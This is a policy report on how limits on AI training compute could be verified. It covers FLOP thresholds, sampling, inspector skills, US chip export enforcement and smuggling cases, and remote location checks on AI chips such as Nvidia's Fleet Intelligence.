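# The skills and equipment needed to verify limits on AI computing and training

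## What has to be checked, and the kinds of skill involved

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. For artificial intelligence, a state or an international body would count another state's AI chips (processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100), inspect the data centers that house them, work out what the chips have been computing, and look for undeclared sites. Researchers have published many designs for doing this but have written much less about which tasks a customs officer could learn in a few weeks, which need a network engineer, and which only a very small number of people could do.

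No agreement to limit AI computing and training exists yet. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The two countries reached a further understanding that November, which the US Treasury Secretary describes in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but it concerns human involvement in military decisions, not computing power.

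### Why the limits fall on computing power

Most detailed proposals limit computing power. They often measure a cluster of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. They measure a training run, the computation that produces or further improves an AI model, by its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Limiting computation is a second-best choice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have preferred to limit what models can do. But they write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A developer can estimate in advance how much computation a training run will take, and growth in computation has been the main source of better models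 in recent years.

Computation is also hard to hide and fairly easy to withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of power, governments can deny others the advanced chips, and rules can set numerical limits in FLOP. Electricity would be a worse target because it has so many other uses, and algorithms or data would be worse because they take up so little space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a verifier can account for AI chips less intrusively than for electricity, algorithms or data. It helps that few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three companies produce high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC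 in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic chips.

Domestic law has already used the amount of computing in a training run as a threshold for regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above a threshold, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that the companies supplied themselves. Ansari points out that neither jurisdiction set up an independent technical means of checking these figures, and a treaty between rivals could hardly rely on unchecked reports.

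As algorithms improve, however, a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about a ninth as much in two years. Their draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Baker and colleagues, who think no fixed limit will work indefinitely, have the more modest aim of using verification to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defenses.

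Most of the numerical limits apply to training and not to inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves, while inference uses them without changing them. Scher and colleagues count as training any process that optimizes parameters, including later fine-tuning of an existing model. The same chips do both training and inference, so a verifier who finds a hall full of busy chips still does not know whether they are answering customers' questions or producing a new model.

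Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference, since chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates, while chips that serve a finished model can often work in small separate groups. The draft treaty therefore allows its technical body to cap the bandwidth between chips, to prevent large training runs while leaving permitted inference possible. Traffic is an imperfect indicator because reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a model after its first training, alternates between generating outputs, which is inference, and updating parameters, which is training. Limiting training also does not address a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference too, by more invasive measures.

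### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier would have to establish. They call the party under inspection the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The owners and users of large clusters first declare, in confidence, which chips they hold and which workloads they ran, a workload being whatever a chip or cluster computes in a given period. The verifier then has four goals:

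- **Declared uses are reported accurately.** The prover really carried out the training or inference it describes, with the model, data and code it names.
- **Declared uses follow the rules.** An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as training on prohibited biological data or releasing a model without a required approval.
- **Known data centers have no undeclared uses.** The chip-hours that a site could have supplied should match the chip-hours that its owner declares. This matching is compute accounting.
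- **No data centers are hidden.** That includes a secret cluster inside a known building and a large stock of chips scattered over many small sites. Chip accounting, which matches the chips made and sold against those registered and found in place, serves this goal.

If all four goals are met, no large use of AI chips can have broken the rules. But a cheat needs to defeat only one of them, and will choose the one where discovery is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it under the weakest goal. They add that a prover might cheat a little on two goals at once, with each violation too small to notice, so they suggest setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the level that the agreement as a whole permits. Because the weakest goal matters most, a verifier can't make up for a shortage of talent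 on one goal with a surplus on another. If nobody on the staff can search for hidden buildings, for example, verification will be weak even if the cryptographers are superb.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to reach the four goals: security features built into AI chips, network taps (devices on data cables that record the traffic or fingerprints of it), analog sensors that measure quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. They think the last three could start with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group of violators. Violators could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve several problems.

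Estimates of how long that would take differ, partly because the designs differ. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years of serious effort, using purpose-built devices installed in the data centers and a further data center that both sides have verified. Ansari, looking at meters built into the chips, cites 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough chips carry them. Built-in meters need less equipment at each site but require the chipmakers' cooperation.

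### What the threshold does to the workload

The amount of checking depends heavily on the FLOP threshold an agreement sets, because a lower threshold can be reached with fewer chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Assuming they achieve 40% of that rate, one chip delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, in a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days, or about 3,200 H100s working for 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs about 320 chips, which is 40 servers with eight chips each.

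Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button", Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for each ban.

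| Proposal | Prohibits training runs above | Monitors or licenses runs above | Monitors or licenses clusters above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 320,000 |
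| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 320,000 |

The compute limits in the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the lowest, estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, which is more than their limit would allow. They set it low to allow for better algorithms, and added a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty.

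Their limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster follows from the same arithmetic. If the chips use a faster, less precise number format and reach 50% utilization, 16 of them take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Under the more cautious assumptions used above, the same 16 chips take about 18 days and five years. Anyone deciding whether a cluster could have crossed a limit must therefore know enough about training to choose the right assumptions, and a prover under suspicion will argue for those that imply slower training.

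A lower threshold means that the rules cover more sites and that more owners are able to break them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Most of these sites do other work, but a verifier would have to check them to know which. If one team could inspect 50 sites a year, annual visits to every site above 10 megawatts would take 7 to 27 teams, and annual visits to every site above 0.1 megawatts would take 200 to 600. Smaller sites are also harder to find, because detection from outside becomes less effective below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A strict limit on training therefore requires more inspectors, and probably more skilled ones.

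### Checking a sample

No inspectorate could examine every chip, or repeat every calculation, so it would check a random sample. If a share p of the items is false, a single random check finds a true one with probability 1 − p, and n checks all find true ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the entries in a chip register are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance takes 29 checks if 10% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false. Sampling is attractive because these numbers hardly change with the size of the register once it is large. With 1% of entries false, 299 checks are enough for 50,000 chips or for a million.

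The number of checks needed depends on how small a missing share of the fleet the verifier must detect, which in turn depends on the training threshold. In a declared fleet of 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days if they went missing. To guard against a 90-day run of that size, the verifier has to notice that 320 chips, or 0.32% of the fleet, are missing, which takes about 930 checks. If the ban applied at 10^27 FLOP instead, 320 missing chips would matter very little.

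The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the items, that the prover cannot predict the choice, and that a check always detects a false item. The last assumption is the weakest. If a check catches only half of the false items, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Drawing a sample and scanning serial numbers is simple work, but someone has to set the sample size beforehand and judge whether an unreadable chip label is a sign of evasion or ordinary wear.

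### Three kinds of work and three levels of skill

Almost every method of verification involves design, operation and judgment, and these jobs call for different people. Design is making the tool or procedure, such as a tamper-evident seal, a sampling plan, or a program that compares records. Operation is its routine use at a site or a desk. Judgment is needed when the result is unclear. A method can be hard to design but very easy to operate, as a home pregnancy test is, so the skill needed for "chip inspection" depends on which job is meant.

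The people who might do the work fall into three groups. An ordinary official is a customs officer, auditor or general inspector who could do the task after weeks of training. A trained specialist has a recognized technical trade, such as network engineering or satellite image analysis, and an inspectorate can hire one on the open market. A rare expert comes from a small pool of chip security researchers, engineers who have managed very large training runs, and intelligence officers with special access.

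Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 712 listed by Google DeepMind for Gemini, though the two companies defined the term differently. Many people with this experience presumably work for the companies that a verifier would inspect, so recruiting them raises questions about loyalty as well as pay.

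Published proposals rarely say what level of skill a task needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. A state can use five on its own, including customs data and financial intelligence. Three are kinds of inspection that need the other state's consent, and two depend on special features in the chips. These categories show who is allowed to do the work, but readers have to infer the skill required from each procedure. Customs services already analyze trade records and banks already report suspicious payments, so ordinary officials could probably spot an odd surge in chip imports after a briefing on what to look for. Verification with self-reporting chips would probably take more specialized skill, at least until such chips have been built.

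Baker and colleagues come closest to dividing the work by skill. Their table of open problems classifies the challenges as hardware, computer science and machine learning, or organizational. It includes designing and manufacturing network taps, testing for code written to deceive a verifier, and running pilot programs, which clearly call for different people. They say that experience in computer security research is especially useful, and that the computer science problems often require knowledge of how software runs close to the hardware. Even security researchers would find the problem unfamiliar. Several of those interviewed said it differs from the scenarios they usually plan for because the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be working together against the verifier.

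The table lists only things to invent for the technical layers, so it covers much of the design work but little of the operation, where most of the staff would be. How much expertise each stage needs depends partly on a choice that Baker and colleagues describe. A verifier can rely on hard-coded tests, which are programs that specify the whole analysis in advance, or on human auditors, who devise new tests as they go. Designers of hard-coded tests need great foresight, but an official could then run the tests and read off a pass or a fail. Human auditors can follow up a suspicion, but every case requires their expertise, and they see intermediate results that the prover may want to keep secret. AI agents might one day replace the auditors, with the advantage that the verifier can erase their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when such agents would be capable and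 reliable enough.

Every test leaves some unclear cases, such as a power reading 4% above what the declared workload should draw, or a repeated calculation that gives almost the declared result. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from least to most burdensome: ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks on a narrow point, demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. A trained specialist could probably handle the first alone. An investigation needs someone who knows the innocent explanations as well as the prover's own engineers do. Halting a rival power's data center over a 4% discrepancy is a political decision, and a government would want the rare expert present when making it.

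## Counting and tracing chips: the United States' export checks

The largest working trial of chip accounting is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China and some other countries since 2022 (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. BIS tries to keep chips away from certain buyers, which is a narrower aim than a treaty's would be, and it has no register of every chip in the world. But checking whether a server sold to Malaysia is still there is much the same job as a treaty inspector would have.

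### The records a chip leaves behind

An AI chip changes hands several times before it reaches a data center. TSMC fabricates the processor and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, also dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to its memory. A server maker such as Gigabyte or Super Micro builds the finished chip into a machine, which may then pass through a distributor and a reseller. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

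| Step | Main records | Who can read them | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Production and test logs | The factory and the chip designer | The eventual owner |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers, invoice | The server maker and its customer | Where the customer installs the machine |
| Distributor or reseller | Invoices, written promises not to divert | The parties to each sale | Buyers further down the chain |
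| Export and import | Customs declarations, any export license | Customs services, BIS for licenses, trade-data firms in some countries | Usually the serial numbers |
| Data center | The owner's inventory, labels on the machines | The owner and any inspectors it admits | Whether the machines stay there |

The entries on factories, customs forms and inventories reflect ordinary industrial practice, and the others come from the cases below.

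A clerk could read any of these records, but nobody holds all of them. BIS can demand some of the missing ones. Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS can issue subpoenas, detain shipments and inspect dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, anywhere in the United States. But foreign factories make most of the AI chips sold abroad, so many shipments never cross an American border. American law still covers some of them through the foreign direct product rule, which restricts goods made abroad with American technology, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) explains. BIS may therefore have jurisdiction over a shipment in Taiwan but need Taiwanese help to inspect it.

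The files are scattered even within the US government. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State help review license applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS did not give these departments ready access to all the relevant information, which it keeps in several classified and unclassified systems.

### What an end-use check can establish

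The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes end-use checks to find out whether goods are where they should be. Axelrod (2023), then its head of export enforcement, defined them for Congress as physical inspections of exports to ensure they comply with the regulations. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. It made 54 of them before shipment, to check the buyer, and the other 1,786 afterwards. Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods, not only AI servers.

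The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill to station more of these officers abroad, lists three purposes of a check: to verify who the parties to the sale are, to assess the risk that they will pass the goods on, and to determine whether they are using the goods as the license and regulations allow. For a rack of AI servers, the officer would presumably bring the invoice and a list of serial numbers, compare the numbers with the labels on the machines, and ask the owner about who uses them.

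A matching label shows that the machine was in the room on the day of the visit, but not whether it will stay there or who is using it over the internet. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If a machine is missing, something may be wrong, but the check does not show where the machine went. It could be in a repair shop, a sister company's building or Shanghai. After a failed or inconclusive check, BIS can put a company on a watch list, deny it export privileges or open an enforcement case.

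Officers are also supposed to pick the most promising targets. That is sensible for catching smugglers, but it means nobody can estimate from the results how many chips are missing, as they could from a random sample.

In most countries, officers have considerable discretion to check goods for up to five years after shipment, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary of a House report. In China, they need the government's approval and must complete the check within 180 days. Beijing once blocked all checks for more than two years. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government failed to schedule checks in time, it could put the unchecked companies on the Entity List. Exporters need a license to send controlled goods to a company on that list, and BIS often refuses one. The threat apparently worked, and officers needed no new skills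 to use it. BIS then completed more than 90 checks on exports to China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*.

### How many people do the work

Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a February hearing that BIS had been working with only 11 export control officers overseas (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at Foreign Affairs South & Central Asia*, 2026). The U.S. House bill to station more officers abroad gives the same number for 2025.

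If 11 officers made 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, each made about 147, or three a week. They often covered several countries and also had to deal with foreign governments and companies. About 1,600 visits a year would be enough to visit every data center above 10 megawatts in the world once, even on the higher estimate of 1,325 sites. But the officers would have to drop all their other work, and at that pace they would have time to do little more than read labels.

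Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, to $235 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists the new enforcement posts:

- 290 enforcement agents
- 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases
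- 40 export control officers abroad
- 38 specialized engineers, who would determine whether products need a license and appear in court as technical witnesses

Engineers would fill about one in eleven of these 425 posts. BIS evidently thinks that it mainly needs more investigators.

Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until 2025, expects no trouble finding agents. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement, Former Senior BIS Agent*, he says he would not be surprised if a job announcement drew thousands of applicants. Training them takes months or longer, because an agent has to know the export regulations well enough to run an investigation. Most field offices have 10 to 12 agents for several states, and an agent may have 30 cases at once. Dunlap thinks engineers on the enforcement side would speed up cases, because agents must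 ask colleagues in Washington whether a product needs a license.

Nobody has worked out how many people BIS will need in the long run. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. GAO found that BIS had last planned for its whole workforce in 2016 and otherwise looked only at the next annual budget. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should draw up a long-term plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further. The department has lost roughly 20% of its staff, according to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), who asked BIS how much of its own staff it had lost.

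### Where the system failed

Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, says in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators exploit BIS's limited staff and that the penalties are too small. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. More staff and higher fines would probably help, but the known cases point to other gaps.

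Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner cites. If those chips were as fast as H100s and someone linked them together, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under 90 days. That amount of computing is the highest of the proposed limits compared in the previous section.

Such estimates are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI, and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models of the total. But Feldgoise points out that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling is still hidden, so the true total could be twice the known amount or ten times as much. The range is this wide because there is no full list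 of chips and owners to count against, and no legal duty on later buyers to keep one current. Better technical knowledge of chips would not narrow the range.

The prosecution involving Super Micro, an American server maker, suggests that paperwork is least reliable when insiders help produce it. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. If the charges are true, an official who compared the company's invoices with the front companies' orders might have found no discrepancies.

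Someone outside the company would have had to question the customers. In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations complained that BIS let chip companies design their own compliance programs and required no meaningful outside review. The staff were mainly investigating ordinary chips found in Russian weapons, but server makers rely on similar programs. They thought BIS lacked will as well as money, because it already had the authority to demand more.

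In the Gigabyte case, the tracing was quick. Bloomberg reported on November 27, 2026 that a data center in Shanghai had a Gigabyte system containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from China. Its reporters identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte said that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the servers had reached Shanghai. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that such a rack would be difficult to smuggle because of its size and weight, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*.

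The manufacturer could identify its buyer within days, but about a year had passed since the shipment. Its safeguard against diversion was a written promise from the customer, and the manufacturer said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. US officers could not have entered the Shanghai building without Beijing's approval. They might have been able to visit the Malaysian customer early in 2026 with a list of serial numbers and ask to see the machines. The visit would have required an officer with time for the trip and a reason to choose that customer, but no expertise in chips.

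The willingness to enforce export limits is most in doubt in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that the company did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers. The US government did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says that Nvidia has found no proof that it smuggled chips. Warren told the December hearing that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and had reportedly muzzled the investigators looking into Megaspeed. Recognizing that a customer has refused an inspection takes no special training, but a company that acts on the refusal loses a customer, and a government may have to act against one of its own most valuable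 companies.

### Why new chips are easier to count than old ones

A treaty could avoid some of these problems for chips not yet made. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. Officials would, by default, refuse any transfer outside the system and would halt production at any factory they could not track. If tracking failed, governments could stop all production. The supply chain is so narrow that inspectors would have only a handful of places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be so large and complex. They concede that thefts in transit would matter more if the training threshold were lower.

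Chips already sold have left those few places and may be in any of thousands of buildings, but analysts can still trace many of them to their owners. Epoch AI has compiled a ledger of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 chips as fast as H100s could complete about 300 simultaneous training runs of 10^24 FLOP each in 90 days.

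This is impressive for an organization with no power to demand records, but a ledger of totals can't support a strict limit. In its simplest form, chip accounting is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped

If the estimate of the chips made is off by 1%, the calculated shortfall is off by 202,000 chips, more than 600 times the 320 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A better analyst could reduce the error but would be unlikely to get it down to a few hundred chips. With a list of serial numbers, an official could identify the missing chips and who last bought them, instead of inferring a shortfall from two large totals. The chipmakers and server makers presumably have most of these numbers already. A treaty could require them to hand over the lists for past years, though investigators would still have to trace each chip through its later sales.

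Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for old chips would at least be a single large task at the start of the treaty, because no more chips can go missing after that if the system for new ones works.

### Paperwork or features in the chip

Members of Congress have proposed that chips help verify their own location. In 2025, Dunlap doubted that companies were ready for this. He expected many false alarms, each of which BIS and the company would have to investigate. "Traceability is probably more realistic," he told Export Compliance Daily. He meant paperwork, end-use checks and understanding how chips move through the supply chain. He would rather see BIS get more money and companies vet their buyers more carefully. Dunlap has spent years on such cases, but he now works at the law firm Akin, and companies would pay much of the cost of new chip features.

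He describes paperwork and site checks as ways to reconstruct what happened. The Gigabyte case supports this view, since serial numbers led back to the buyer in three days. But it was reporters who raised the alarm, a year late. A remote check might have revealed the problem sooner. In CSET's simulations, such checks were more cost-effective than physical inspections, which CSET would keep mainly for follow-up.

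### Who could do each step

Ordinary officials could do most of the routine counting, judging by these procedures. At a packaging plant, they could compare the number of chips that leave with the number in the production log. The inspectorate would need a specialist who has worked in semiconductor manufacturing to check that the log is complete and that nobody is recording good chips as scrap. Customs officers could compare declarations with licenses and open a few crates, if they were taught to recognize AI servers.

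An ordinary official with a barcode scanner and a camera could check the labels on machines at the data center against a list of serial numbers. Checking that the right chip is inside a labeled machine is harder and would take a technician. If machines are missing, an investigator takes over the case, and must be able to subpoena bank records, trace the owners of front companies and recognize a false invoice. Such investigators need training, but Dunlap's account suggests that BIS could recruit plenty of people to train if it had the money. The engineers who decide whether a product falls under the rules and the statisticians who estimate how much smuggling remains hidden also come from established professions.

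Rare experts would mostly help choose where to look. BIS already uses intelligence, trade data and industry tips to find possible diversion. An intelligence officer who can identify the real buyer behind a new company in Malaysia may save inspectors hundreds of visits.

The most important piece of equipment would probably be a shared database of chips' serial numbers, owners and locations. BIS is poorly equipped to run one now because its core computer systems date from 2006 and have had only piecemeal repairs since, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Software engineers could build a better system with ordinary commercial technology. It would be harder to get every manufacturer, reseller and data center to report each sale or move, and to get rival governments to agree on who may read the entries.

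## Locating chips remotely: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

A shared register of chips would be easier to keep up to date if officials could locate the chips remotely. Congress is close to requiring some check on the location of advanced chips sold abroad, and Nvidia already has software that it says can help. Both could help officials decide which data centers to visit, though neither would replace the visits.

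### How response time limits distance

The best-known method relies on a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A location check then takes four steps:

1. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
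3. The chip sends the signed number back.
4. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to go there and back, so

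maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply arrives over fiber within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. Even Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler could shorten the delay by replacing the fiber with a chain of radio links, because radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, but that would raise the limit only to 1,500 km.

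No reply can travel faster than light, so a quick one is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can easily delay it. Ordinary congestion also slows replies, and *AI Compute Governance*, a proposal for location checks, warns that this would cause false alarms. Engineers can reduce the problem by repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply. They can also use several landmarks, since the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

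The result is still a region, not an address. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. That hardly matters in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

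A treaty would often need more precision than this. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in the wrong country, but under a treaty between the United States and China, either side might move chips from a declared data center to a secret one 30 km away in the same country. The move would add about 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, which normal network variation could hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes some advantage in the imprecision, because a state could let others check its chips without revealing exactly where they are. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with security cameras could start at once if states let them in, whereas remote checks probably need chips that are harder to tamper with.

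Their main worry is theft of the private key. A smuggler who extracted it could put a copy on an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shanghai. The computer would give quick, correctly signed replies, so the chip would appear to be in Singapore. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by physical features of its hardware instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

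Location also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or for whom, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. The response times are the same whoever is using the chip.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly as a tool for running large numbers of GPUs, the type of AI chip it sells. Data center owners can use it for free by installing a small program on each server. The program reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilization and faults but cannot change any settings. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Owners can see all their chips on a dashboard and ask for an alert when one fails or sits idle.

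The service also checks daily, or on request, that the chips are genuine. Each chip measures its own firmware, the low-level software built into it, and signs the measurements. A second Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. For an H100, an auditor would have to rely on readings from a server that the owner controls.

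It is less clear how the tool establishes location. In its description, Nvidia says that owners can group machines enrolled at the same site, but does not mention measuring reply times. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and server readings. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location during audits. If the location is what the owner entered at enrollment, a valid signature proves that the chip is genuine but not where it is.

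On November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face questions in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers after delivery. It gave no starting date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

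The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's ledger. Until then, owners had presumably installed it for help with maintenance. The new rule will increase coverage, but Nvidia's announcement mentions only neoclouds, not the resellers and front companies through which smugglers have bought chips.

TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reported that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of the tool as a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Perhaps Nvidia stores the data but its compliance staff do not look at it, or owners will download reports and give them to BIS. An auditor would need to know which, because an owner who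 prepares the report can leave out missing machines.

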